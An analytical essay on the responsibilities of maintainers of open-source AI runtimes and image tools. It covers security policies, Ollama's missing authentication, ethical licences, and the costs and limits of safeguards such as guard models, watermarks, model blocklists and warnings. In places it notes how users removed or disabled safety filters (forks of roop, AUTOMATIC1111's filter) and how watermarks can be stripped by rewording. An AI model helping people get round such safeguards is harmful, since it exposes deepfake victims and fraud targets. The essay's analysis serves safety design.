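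Storm's conviction has little direct bearing on AI tools, because running a language model doesn't require a money transmitter's licence. The two unresolved charges are more relevant, since they concern an alleged agreement to help other people commit crimes. Two Supreme Court cases show how courts have usually distinguished supplying criminals from conspiring with them. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not join the distillers' conspiracy merely by knowing what the goods were for. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had kept selling a country doctor far more morphine than any legitimate practice could use.

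llama.cpp's maintainers are in a safer position than the sugar sellers, who at least knew their customers. Ollama Cloud could come closer to the wholesaler if its staff learned that a customer was using the service to run a fraud, and they kept selling that customer more capacity.

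## What responsibilities do maintainers accept?

The maintainers of the best-known runtimes accept responsibility for security flaws in their own code, within limits that vary by project. They leave almost everything else to the people who run the software, including who can access it and what it is used for. The security policies of llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama don't cover harm that users do to others with a model's output.

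A security policy is for people who have found a bug, so the omission isn't surprising. Rules against misuse normally appear in terms of use, and of these three projects only Ollama seems to have any.

### Which flaws will they fix?

In a version of llama.cpp's *Security Policy* from early 2026, the maintainers call themselves "a team of volunteers" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. They count flaws in the core library, the GGUF code and most of the bundled server as vulnerabilities. They want people to report flaws in the web interface and experimental features as ordinary issues instead, along with bugs that only let an attacker knock the service offline. Every vulnerability report must include a working demonstration, and the maintainers reject reports written entirely by AI.

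This list of what counts as a vulnerability seems to date from 11 January 2026, when the project accepted *security* by ngxson (2026), a change whose stated aim was to narrow "the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". An older version of llama.cpp's *Security Policy* has no such list.

The narrower rules may explain why the project closed Tokarev and Itach's reports of memory flaws, the first of them that same month. The researchers hadn't taken over the server, so a maintainer could have classed the server flaws as mere crashes. It is unclear whether anyone reasoned this way.

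The policy also has an awkward gap. The maintainers advise against using llama-server on an untrusted network, and they don't treat anything covered by that advice as a vulnerability. They accept responsibility for flaws in the server, but hold users responsible for putting it on the internet, where those flaws would matter most. The warning is fair to a programmer who reads security files, but less useful to a newcomer who ran the one-line installer and started the server with the next command.

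vLLM's maintainers have a more formal process. Under vLLM's *Security Policy*, a team sorts reports into four levels of severity, fixes the two most serious kinds in private and handles the others in public. Organisations that ship or use vLLM can apply to hear about serious flaws early, typically a few days before the fix comes out. They need a large deployment, an established security team or a record of contributing code, so a small business with one server probably wouldn't qualify.

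The maintainers also tell operators what vLLM doesn't protect. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that traffic between the machines in a cluster is insecure by default. An operator can require an API key (a password that a program sends with each request), but the key protects only some of the server's addresses. A request to `/invocations` reaches the same model without one. The maintainers therefore recommend putting the server behind a reverse proxy, a separate program that decides which requests to let through.

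vLLM's maintainers have deliberately left unfixed at least one serious flaw, which allowed an attacker to run code on clusters using vLLM's old engine. According to OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026), that engine was already off by default and the repair would have been "fairly invasive", so the maintainers told anyone still using it to secure their network. Leaving the flaw unfixed seems defensible for a retired engine whose users mostly have system administrators.

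Ollama's maintainers commit to less. In the version of *Security* released with Ollama 0.9.0, they promise to "actively work to resolve security issues" and give an email address for reports. They don't define a vulnerability or set a timetable. They encourage users to install updates, watch for unusual activity and secure access to any instance they host.

### Terms of use and catalogue rules

Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the company's website, software and APIs, place all the risk on users as far as a contract can. Users must be at least 18, and they may not use the services for unlawful purposes or transmit "harmful, offensive, or illegal content". They are solely responsible for checking outputs, and they agree to cover the company's costs if their use leads to a claim against it. Someone who has never paid Ollama can recover at most $100 from it.

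These terms fit the cloud service much better than the desktop program. They forbid using Ollama's services to develop competing products, while the MIT licence on the code allows it. A person who builds the program from the public code has arguably accepted only the licence. Ollama can close a cloud customer's account, but its *Privacy Policy* says the company doesn't see the prompts of someone who runs a model locally.

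For the models in Ollama's catalogue, the terms contain only these general bans and a procedure for removing material that infringes copyright. They don't require anyone to test what a model refuses or to label models that refuse nothing. Ollama's library has for years included uncensored models such as llama2-uncensored. Offering them is lawful and many people have good reasons to want them, but the company chooses what its official library contains.

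llama.cpp and vLLM seem to have no terms of use apart from their licences. Where a local user is subject to any rules on use, they usually come with the weights. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, for instance, users agree not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for violence, terrorism or the exploitation of children. All ten leading developers that researchers examined in 2023 published rules of this kind, but Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found little information about how the developers put them into practice. llama.cpp will load Llama 3.2 for someone who has never read Meta's policy. Meta wrote the rules but can't see the user, and the maintainers of the software that handles the prompt never agreed to enforce them.

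### The dispute over a password for Ollama

People have been asking Ollama's maintainers for built-in authentication since October 2023. The fullest account is *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), a report critical of the project from LeakIX, which runs a search engine for exposed systems. In the first request, issue 849 in the project's public tracker, a user asked how to secure the interface with an API key and was told to use nginx, a common reverse proxy. The maintainers closed a second request, issue 1053, after more than 25 comments.

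In 2024 a contributor to Ollama submitted working code for password protection as pull request 6223 (a pull request is a proposed change that maintainers can accept or decline). Jeffrey Morgan, Ollama's co-founder, declined it and suggested using a proxy "for the time being". Three more pull requests for authentication stalled or failed.

LeakIX quotes two reasons the project has given for not building authentication into Ollama. In December 2024, Morgan explained that people need different kinds of authentication, so the team preferred to keep Ollama focused on an interface that any proxy could protect. The following month, another member of the project closed issue 8536 with the comment that Ollama is an inference engine and that "other functionality is added by external projects".

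LeakIX calls this negligence. It is not a neutral source, but its account gives the issue numbers, so anyone can look up the exchanges. In November 2026, Ollama's own documentation still stated that the local interface "does not require authentication".

Morgan's reason has some merit. A bank may want Ollama to work with its staff login system, while a student may want a single password, and incomplete protection can give false confidence. vLLM's API key, for example, leaves several endpoints unprotected, so its maintainers also recommend a proxy. But an optional key wouldn't stop the bank from using its own system. *Implement optional API Key Authentication for Secure Server-Client Communication* (ShadovvBeast, 2023) proposed a similar feature for llama.cpp, and Gerganov approved it in December 2023. Ollama's company requires a key for direct access to its own cloud servers, where a stranger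 would be using the company's hardware.

LeakIX's preferred remedy, a single setting where the owner can store a key, also has a weakness. LeakIX estimates that adding it would take about 20 lines of code. But the setting would be optional, and LeakIX's main complaint is that ordinary users don't take optional precautions. Someone who opens the port without thinking about strangers probably won't set a key either.

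A better model is Redis, a widely used database that LeakIX cites as a precedent. Redis used to accept connections from anywhere without a password, and attackers compromised thousands of copies. Since 2016 it has refused outside connections unless the owner has deliberately configured it to accept them. MongoDB, another database, changed its defaults after attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms. Ollama's local-only default is safer than either database's original default, but a Redis-style check would protect owners who change it and forget to set a password. Neither of the quoted reasons is an argument against such a check or a plain warning.

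### Why maintainers leave ethics to the user

These choices follow long-standing norms. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that decides which licences count as open source, sets ten conditions in its definition. The sixth forbids a licence from restricting use in any "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The first freedom listed by the Free Software Foundation, an older group, is likewise that anyone may run the program for any purpose.

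David Gray Widder, who studies how software developers think about ethics, sets out the case for this rule in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022). The Free Software Foundation opposes even a ban on using software for torture, because it believes nobody could enforce it. People also disagree about what is wrong. If developers each set their own bans, such as on use in war or meat production, a company that combines hundreds of components can't keep track of them and may turn to proprietary software instead. The OSI openly accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

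The other norm is the "as is" bargain behind the licences' disclaimers, in which users accept the software without a warranty. The bargain is fair between author and user, particularly if the author is unpaid, but the woman in the faked video got nothing from it.

Maintainers hold one another to ethical standards, but these are mostly about how projects treat each other. NobodyWho's post on being good stewards of open source covers crediting llama.cpp, sending improvements back to shared libraries (its developers count more than 30) and respecting common file formats. Those are real obligations, and Ollama's critics think it has neglected them, but none of them concerns people harmed by a model's outputs.

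Some developers outside open source also leave ethics to the user. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an interview study of AI developers in industry, the respondents wanted to prevent harm but ultimately passed the main responsibility to their users, regardless of how responsible they felt personally. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury, and of responsibility as meeting contracts, customers' expectations and the law. Maintainers might well have reached the same position without knowing about freedom zero.

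### Why runtimes rarely adopt responsible-use licences

Some programmers want software licences to forbid unethical uses. In 2019, Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids using the software to violate human rights. The main licences of this kind in AI are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The developers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both released their weights under RAIL terms in 2022. These terms list forbidden uses, such as harming children, and require anyone who shares the model or a modified version to pass on the same restrictions.

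*A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source* (Ehmke, 2020) opens its case for the movement with a parable from the 1960s about a locksmith and a mysterious, well-dressed stranger who walks into the shop. The comparison fits a developer who builds something for a client better than it fits the maintainers of a runtime like llama.cpp, who never see the people who download it.

Runtimes also have practical reasons to avoid such licences. A runtime with forbidden uses would no longer be open source by the OSI's definition. Debian, a free operating system that many servers run, could no longer include llama.cpp in its main collection, which accepts only software without such restrictions. Corporate lawyers who quickly approve the MIT licence would have to read the new one. Many programmers would object to releasing their contributions on narrower terms, and anyone could fork the last MIT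 version. llama.cpp's usefulness depends on hundreds of other products including it, so its maintainers would lose more from such a licence than the developer of a single model does.

In return, maintainers would gain little against criminals. Someone who ignores the law on abuse images won't obey a licence, and the maintainers wouldn't find out. A licence could achieve more against a company that sells an undressing app, since a registered business has a name, an address and something to lose in a copyright suit. *Stronger Together* (2023) considers ethical charters, licences and technical documentation as a set. Using them together seems more realistic, because a licence alone relies on somebody noticing the breach and paying a lawyer.

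FaceFusion appears to be an exception. Its developer has moved the project from the MIT licence to a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) for applications and source code. The change makes sense for a tool with one foreseeable kind of abuse and few products built on it. A text engine would need a much longer list of forbidden uses, and most of them would already be crimes.

### What deepfake developers told researchers

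The best evidence of how maintainers think about misuse comes from *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews with contributors to an open-source face-swapping tool used to make deepfakes. The contributors knew that many people used such tools to make pornography of women who hadn't consented. Widder notes in the Stack Overflow article that most deepfakes online were of this kind.

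Ehmke sorts the contributors' reasons for denying responsibility into four arguments. They invoke freedom zero (the freedom to run a program for any purpose), appeal to openness itself, compare the technology to a hammer, or say that somebody would have built it anyway.

The hammer comparison is much weaker for a single-purpose face-swapper than it would be for llama.cpp. The inevitability argument is the same as the substitution argument and has the same limits.

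Widder and colleagues distinguish harms that come from how developers build a system from harms that come from how people use it. The contributors felt able to deal with the first kind, and openness helped because anyone could inspect the code and report a fault. They felt they had almost no control over use, because the licence let anyone run the program and users could remove any restriction the contributors added. The OSI similarly writes in its notes for an interview with Widder, *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*, that open source allows more scrutiny of harms from development and less accountability for harms from use.

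Even so, the contributors made it known that they disapproved of non-consensual pornography, showcased legitimate uses of the tool, and refused technical help to people who seemed to be making sexual deepfakes. None of this forbade anything, but the software was fiddly, and beginners who couldn't get an answer in the project's own forum had a harder time. How many gave up as a result is unknown. The contributors acted as if they had some influence, so "we can't control what users do" was never quite their whole view. Refusing help would work less well now that beginners can use one-click installers and ask AI assistants their questions.

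Widder and Dawn Nafus's *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023) looked beyond one project. They interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and academia about the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. Many didn't think these questions were theirs to answer. Because they built modules that other people would combine, they tended to see harm as something for people earlier or later in the chain to address. Widder and Nafus think checklists make this worse because they are written as if each engineer could see and control the whole system. They would start from what engineers can see from their own position and from the people they already deal with.

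With runtimes such as llama.cpp, the maintainers assign responsibility to the operator, the operator assigns it to the model's developer, and the developer points to its use policy. Each has a reasonable argument. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this kind of situation a "nobody's fault" environment, and adds that poor record-keeping along the chain makes it hard to find out where something went wrong.

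Both of Widder's studies are limited as evidence about today's maintainers. The deepfake interviews took place before llama.cpp existed, and the interviewees were building a tool with an obvious abusive use, so they had probably thought about misuse more than most. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of people who maintain language-model runtimes. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which Widder later co-wrote with 22 others, some of them from Mozilla and the OSI, covers openness in AI more broadly.

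### Pressure from GitHub and the big labs

Most of these projects keep their code on GitHub, whose rules are stricter than the open-source definition. Since 2024, GitHub has banned projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and projects that encourage or suggest that use. As in American copyright law and section 99 of the British act, much depends on how the developers present the tool. A general image program is allowed unless its description suggests using it to make such images.

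GitHub had removed such code before it adopted that wording. In 2019 the makers of DeepNude, an app that altered photographs of women to make them appear naked, withdrew it after a public outcry, and versions of the code soon appeared on GitHub. GitHub removed them under its rules on obscene content. It told the news site Motherboard that it didn't proactively monitor uploads but did investigate reports of abuse.

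That approach misses a lot. In January 2025 *Wired* found more than a dozen programs on GitHub linked to making sexual deepfakes, despite the new rules. Removal also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and a copy uploaded under a new name stays up until somebody reports it. Still, a maintainer who loses a GitHub page loses the bug reports, the contributors and the address that tutorials link to. For maintainers who want their project to be respectable, the risk of losing the page is probably a stronger incentive than any licence.

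Large AI companies have been vaguer about who should do what. When Reuters asked about the exposed Ollama servers in January 2026, in the story Carrier Management republished, Meta declined to answer questions about developers' responsibilities and pointed to its protection tools and its guide to responsible use. Google, Anthropic and Ollama didn't respond.

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, told Reuters that the company assesses the risks of self-hosted and internet-exposed use before it releases a model. He called for a shared commitment from "creators, deployers, researchers, and security teams", a list that doesn't clearly include the people who write the runtime. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, thinks that responsibility is shared once a model is released. In her view, labs aren't answerable for every misuse, but they still have a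 duty to anticipate foreseeable harms, document risks and supply tools and guidance for reducing them. Adams was talking about labs, but a runtime's maintainers could do all three as well.

### How far does "unpaid" still excuse them?

The usual objection to asking more of maintainers is that they are unpaid and will quit if the work becomes a burden. This is clearly true of hobbyists, who may include bartowski and FaceFusion's developer. Even llama.cpp is short-staffed, since its security policy includes an appeal for collaborators to help review private reports.

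The description is out of date for the leading projects, since llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama all now have companies behind them. Other businesses also earn money from the same code. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) describes vLLM as "a community-driven project", but Red Hat also ships it in commercial products.

Funding helps maintainers answer security reports within 90 days, test compressed models before offering them, and write warnings about open ports. But a Hugging Face employee knows no more than a volunteer about what a stranger types into a model on a laptop, so paid maintainers can still argue that they don't know how their tools are used, even when they can't claim to lack money.

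Companies also tend to spend on their customers' problems, and people who receive scam emails or appear in faked videos don't buy support contracts. When Red Hat dealt with a flaw in one of vLLM's features for clusters, it could reassure its customers that its products left the feature off by default, but that didn't help anyone else running vLLM. Morgan, writing about security in November 2026, concentrates on business leaders' questions about where their data goes, who can see it and how long a provider keeps it.

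The password dispute is a poor example of overwork. Volunteers had written the code several times, and a company with paying customers turned it down. Maintaining the feature would have taken the company real work, but Morgan's stated objection was about what kind of program Ollama should be.

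## Can safeguards be built into inference software, and do they last?

Maintainers can build safeguards into inference software, and most need few resources to run. Whether a safeguard lasts depends largely on whom it protects. People tend to leave one on when it protects them, like a password on their own server, and to turn it off when it gets in their way. They can always remove a safeguard from open-source software because they can change the code.

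Users also differ in how much effort they will put into causing harm. Careless users mean no harm, like the owner who opens Ollama to the network without considering that strangers could use it. Opportunists will do something harmful if it is easy, like a teenager who tries an undressing app on a classmate's photograph, but many give up when it becomes difficult. Determined abusers will spend days getting round a safeguard.

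In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang similarly distinguish reckless use, which comes from "misguided or uninformed actions", from deliberate misuse. Their report follows a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024. They argue that product-safety rules should also address recklessness, and that misuse may call for public-safety measures. Opportunists fall between these two categories, and much of the disagreement about filters concerns them.

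### Closed ports and automatic passwords

With a secure network default, the program initially accepts connections only from its own machine. If the owner opens it to the network, it refuses outside connections until a key exists. It then compares the key in each request with the stored one and rejects requests that don't match. The comparison takes a tiny fraction of a second and almost no memory.

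The program can also create the key itself. Jupyter Notebook, a popular open-source programming tool that runs in a browser, has done this since 2016. When it starts, it generates a random token and shows the owner a link containing it. Owners get a password automatically, whereas they would have to think of one with the optional setting that LeakIX proposed for Ollama.

llama.cpp and vLLM support keys, unlike Ollama's local interface, but neither seems to create one automatically.

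A sample settings file can undo a cautious default. The documentation of InvokeAI, an open-source image generator, shows a sample with the address 0.0.0.0 and the comment "serve the app on your local network". Anyone who copies the sample opens the program to other computers. These could include strangers' computers, but the comment contains no warning about that.

An automatic key would stop most strangers from using an exposed server, whether they found it by chance or by searching. It wouldn't restrict the owner, who could turn it off but has good reasons not to, since the files and the electricity bill are the owner's. It raises no privacy or censorship objection because the program doesn't inspect what anyone writes. The main drawback is that existing users' scripts would stop working after an update, but maintainers could mostly avoid this by requiring keys only on new installations.

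### Guard models

The simplest prompt filter compares meanings. It turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the prompt is about, and measures the distance from the embeddings of forbidden prompts. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) sets out the general rule for image generators. In slightly different notation, the software discards a prompt $p$ if, for any forbidden prompt $p^*$,

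$$d\big(f(p),\, f(p^*)\big) < \tau$$

where $f$ produces the embedding, $d$ measures distance and $\tau$ is a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more harmful prompts, and more harmless ones too.

A guard model is a separate classifier that can take more context into account. The serving tool puts the user's prompt inside a longer one that lists the forbidden categories, and the guard model outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the prompt passes, the main model generates an answer. The tool then gives the guard model both the prompt and the answer, and holds the answer back unless it passes too. A tool that displays words as the model produces them can check in batches instead, but the user may see the start of a harmful answer.

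Meta's Llama Guard 3 works in this way and comes in sizes of about 8 billion and 1 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight these take roughly 4 gigabytes and half a gigabyte, so the larger one would double the memory that an 8-billion-weight model needs. Suppose a 200-token prompt gets a 300-token answer. The main model processes 500 tokens. The guard model processes 200 in the first check and 500 in the second, plus its own instructions. Leaving those instructions aside, the small guard model adds

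$$\frac{700 \times 1}{500 \times 8} \approx 18\%$$

to the computation, and the large one adds 140 per cent. The delay is smaller than these figures suggest, because a model reads text much faster than it writes it.

Ollama's library includes guard models, and llama.cpp and vLLM can run them like any other model. None of the three appears to use one to check every prompt by default.

False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. Suppose 100,000 prompts include 100 harmful ones, and a filter catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It blocks

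$$100 \times 0.90 = 90 \text{ harmful prompts}$$

$$99{,}900 \times 0.01 = 999 \text{ harmless prompts}$$

Only about 8 per cent of the blocked prompts are harmful, because harmless prompts are so common in this example that a filter with a small error rate still blocks many of them.

The result gets worse if harmful users turn the filter off and everyone else leaves it on. The table assumes that each harmful user sends the same number of prompts.

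| Harmful users who turn it off | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 11 |
| 50% | 45 | 999 | 22 |
| 90% | 9 | 999 | 111 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 999 | 1,110 |

The false alarms also affect some users more than others. A nurse who asks about overdoses, a crime novelist or a security researcher may run into the filter every day, while most people never see it. A hosted service can review their complaints, but someone running a model on their own laptop can only turn the filter off. Researchers who study a model's own behaviour also need its unfiltered answers. For these reasons, a filter in a runtime would need an off switch even if users couldn't add one themselves.

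Maintainers could soften the filter so that it shows the category it detected and lets the user continue. That would help a careless user who didn't expect a harmful answer, and it might deter some opportunists. A filter on a shared server can be stricter, because the people who send prompts can't change its settings. The first row of the table is a reasonable guide to what an operator could achieve on such a server, and the last row is a reasonable guide to what a maintainer could expect against determined abusers who run the software at home.

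### Watermarks

A watermark makes AI output recognisable later. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. Suppose each list has half the tokens. The software raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, picks a token in the usual way, and makes a new division for the next one. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If $G$ of $T$ tokens are green, the test is

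$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would be green. If 140 are green, $z$ is 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million times. A 20-token message with 14 green tokens has the same proportion, but chance would produce at least that many about once in 17 times. The method therefore suits essays better than short scam messages. It also works poorly on text with little freedom of wording, such as computer code.

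The extra computation for each token is small. Hugging Face's Transformers library has included this scheme and Google's SynthID Text since 2024, but a programmer has to turn them on. Image programs have a similar option. According to InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, the program can hide the word "InvokeAI" in each picture but doesn't do so by default. The watermark makes the file moderately larger, and some people have reported worse image quality. An earlier version of the page, *NSFW Checker*, says that in November 2022 the team left the feature out because the available library couldn't reliably read its own watermarks.

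If every copy of an open-source tool uses a watermarking key from the public code, anyone can work out how to remove the watermark or add it to text a person wrote. If each user has a private key, nobody else can check for the watermark without that user's help. A hosted service avoids this dilemma by keeping the key to itself.

Watermarks help honest publishers label what they share as AI-generated, and they help commercial providers meet the EU's duty to mark output. They don't prevent the harm from a fake sexual image, which humiliates the person in it even if software can detect that it's fake. Determined abusers can also turn watermarking off or have another model reword the text. Srikumar and colleagues consider it particularly hard to make watermarks survive such changes where people commonly modify the software.

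The privacy risk depends on what the mark contains. A program's name reveals little, but a mark that identified the user could expose a whistleblower. The 2022 version of InvokeAI already wrote the user's prompt into each image file's metadata, which someone sharing a picture might not realise.

### Signatures and blocklists

To sign a model, the publisher computes a fingerprint of the file and encrypts it with a private key that only the publisher holds. The runtime computes the fingerprint again and uses the publisher's public key to check that the two match. At 2 gigabytes a second, this takes two or three seconds for a 5-gigabyte file, and the runtime needs to do it only once. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool for models in April 2025. Runtimes don't generally require signatures, although Ollama compares each download with a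 fingerprint from its own catalogue.

A signature protects careless users from a model file that somebody altered on its way to them. It doesn't show that the original was safe, because the makers of a doctored model can sign it like anyone else. A runtime could go further and accept only models from approved publishers, but then whoever approved the publishers would decide which models people could run on their own computers, and many people use local models to avoid that kind of control.

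With a blocklist, the runtime refuses to load any file whose fingerprint matches that of a known abusive model. An organisation such as the IWF could publish the fingerprints without distributing the models, so maintainers could use the list without possessing anything illegal. But the list would need to be long, because each compressed version of a model has a different fingerprint. For example, bartowski offers 23 versions of one small Qwen model, and blocking an abusive model distributed that way would take 23 entries.

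Exact copies are still common enough for a list to be useful. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how users then archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. A shared list might have caught the unaltered copies on the day they were uploaded.

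No major runtime seems to include a list of this kind, but web browsers do something similar. Firefox, which is open source, checks web addresses against Google's list of dangerous sites by default. It keeps a shortened copy of the list on the user's computer, so most checks don't reveal what the user is reading. Users can turn this off, but they have little reason to, because the list protects them from fraud and malware. A list of abusive models would mainly protect other people, so someone who wanted to load one of those models would have good reason to turn it off.

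Keeping the list on the user's machine would deal with most of the privacy objection. The censorship objection depends on who adds the entries and which models they list. A list of models that are illegal to possess is much easier to defend than a list of "uncensored" ones.

### Warnings

A warning works best when someone is about to take the risk. Ollama could show one and ask for confirmation when an owner opens the port to the network. llama.cpp and vLLM have warnings in their documentation, which an owner may never read. Quantizers who test their files could also put a warning on the download page of any file that refuses requests less often than the original model.

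Evidence from browsers suggests that people heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million warnings displayed by Firefox and Chrome. People ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. But they ignored 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which appeared more often and were frequently false alarms. If a runtime displayed a general caution at every launch, people would probably learn to ignore it.

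Warnings use almost no computing resources, but a server program that starts automatically in the background writes them to a log that the owner may never open. Such a program should refuse to start until the owner has confirmed the setting.

A warning won't discourage someone who wants to do harm. It might even help them, because they could use published refusal rates to find the files with the lowest rates. This added risk seems small, since publishers already advertise uncensored models by name.

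### Usage reports

vLLM reports some usage by default. It sends its developers anonymous details such as the type of processor, the model's architecture and the software version, but not the prompts. An operator can turn this off with one setting. Reports like these can't reveal misuse, but they could tell maintainers how many servers still run a version with a known flaw.

To detect misuse, the software would have to report prompts, or at least a guard model's verdicts on them. Suppose Ollama's 10 million monthly users each sent 100 prompts a month, with the same share of harmful prompts and the same filter as before. Ollama's staff would receive about 10.9 million reports a month, more than anyone could review, and about 10 million of them would concern harmless prompts. Hackers, police forces and divorce lawyers would also be interested in the collected private conversations.

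In 2021 Apple proposed a much narrower plan, in which iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. It abandoned the plan the following year after strong objections from privacy groups and security researchers. Monitoring conversations in a runtime would be less reliable than matching known pictures, because the software would have to infer what a conversation meant. A determined abuser could also evade the monitoring by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

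The likely effects of all these measures on each kind of user are as follows.

| Safeguard | Careless users | Opportunists | Determined abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed port and automatic key | Large benefit | Stops most who look for open servers | Use their own machine |
| Guard model on a personal computer | Catches some unexpected output | Deters some if on by default | Turn it off |
| Guard model on a shared server | Catches some unexpected output | Blocks most obvious requests | Go elsewhere |
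| Watermark | Labels what they share | May deter a few | Turn it off |
| Signature check | Catches altered downloads | No effect | No effect |
| Blocklist | Stops accidental downloads of listed models | Stops unaltered copies | Turn it off or change the file |
| Warning | Large benefit if well timed | Little effect | No effect |
| Misuse reports | Expose innocent people's prompts | Might deter some | Turn them off |

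The column for opportunists is the most uncertain, because it depends on how many would bother to find out how to turn the safeguards off. Image software has had filters long enough to provide some evidence on this.

### What happened to the filters in image software?

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a safety checker, a classifier that screens each finished picture for sexual content. InvokeAI's version blurs the pictures it flags. The checker needs 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 that the generator uses, and adds around one second per picture. It won't run on graphics cards with less than 6 gigabytes of memory.

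The InvokeAI team reports that the checker rarely misses sexual images but often misses violent ones, and that it sometimes flags innocent pictures. The team therefore calls it an "NSFW (not safe for work) checker" instead of a "safety checker".

InvokeAI kept the checker but made it optional. In 2022 users could choose during installation whether to turn it on by default, and by 2023 they could switch it on or off in the program's settings. A contributor wrote in *feat*, a proposed update to this code, that the checker and the watermark had real uses "even if they aren't used all that frequently".

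Another popular program, AUTOMATIC1111's web interface for Stable Diffusion, once had a filter that users could turn on. Its author, AUTOMATIC, deleted the filter from the main program and published one as a separate add-on, which users have to install themselves. According to its description, *stable diffusion webui nsfw censor* replaces flagged pictures with black squares. Ecosyste.ms' *stable-diffusion-webui-nsfw-censor* shows that the add-on dates from December 2022 and was last changed in March 2023. It had 119 stars, a kind of GitHub bookmark, while the main program has well over 100,000. Stars measure interest rather than use, but the gap suggests that few people wanted the filter once they had to install it separately.

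Filters have done better where one person runs the software for others. In May 2024, *feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker* (rickstaa, 2024) added the same checker to an open-source program for running image models as a service, first as an option and then on by default. According to its *Safety Checker* documentation, the hosting company Eachlabs lets customers turn off its filter for many models, but not its rules against child abuse material.

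PhotoPrism's *NSFW Detection* describes a similar filter in a photo library, mainly for people who manage shared collections. It can reject sexual pictures at upload. The program screens uploads unless the administrator allows such pictures, but PhotoPrism's sample settings allow them, so anyone who starts from the sample has no upload screening. InvokeAI's sample similarly opens the program to the network.

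Face-swapping projects have had a similar history. The face-swapper roop, released in 2023, included a check that stopped it from processing nudity, and people soon published forks without the check. FaceFusion also has a content filter, and recent versions won't start if the filter's code has been altered. That may stop a casual edit, but anyone who forks the project can remove both the filter and the code that protects it. A code host has more influence over the version that most people find. After GitHub disabled the face-swapping add-on ReActor in early 2025, its developer brought it back with a nudity detector.

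Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's filter did not substantially hinder misuse, because people who downloaded the system could easily disable it. They think changes to the model itself last longer. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data for version 2, but seems to have relaxed this restriction for the later SDXL after users complained. The researchers counted the models for generating sexual content that people built from each version and shared on Civitai.

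| Version | Sexual models | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 |

The raw count exaggerates the effect of removing the data. The ratios imply that people built only about 930 other models from version 2, compared with roughly 76,000 from version 1, so they mostly avoided version 2 for every purpose. Relative to other uses, sexual use still fell by about 60 per cent, which is a large drop, and nobody seems to have shown that a removable filter achieved anything similar. Kamachee and colleagues note that changes in design or taste may explain part of the drop.

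They also argue that imperfect obstacles are worth having, because many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on piracy in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although anyone could still find the material with some effort. The comparison is imperfect, since a maintainer doesn't control forks the way a search engine controls its results. But it suggests that filters turned on by default could stop a minority of opportunists, as long as the easiest version to find has the filter.

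A filter also restricts lawful uses. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs much the same abilities to make consensual sexual images as non-consensual ones, and that some countries may protect the consensual ones as speech. A classifier can't detect consent from the finished image. This is a good reason for a general image program to let adults turn the filter off, but a weaker one for a face-swapper, whose images nearly always show a real person.

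Some laws give developers a reason to keep a filter that users can remove. Since April 2025, Arkansas has let its attorney general sue the provider or developer of image-generation technology that lacked "reasonable safeguards" if somebody used it to make a deepfake. It is unclear whether courts would accept a filter that users can delete as a reasonable safeguard in Arkansas, or as enough for the UK's "all reasonable steps" defence.

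### Banknotes and birth dates

Banknote detection is the older of two other attempts to put safeguards into general-purpose software. In 2003 Adobe added a module to its image editor Photoshop that looks for a hidden pattern in pictures of banknotes. If it finds the pattern, Photoshop refuses to process the picture. A group of central banks developed the system and supplies it to companies without the source code. Manufacturers adopt it voluntarily, though a request from the world's central banks is hard to ignore.

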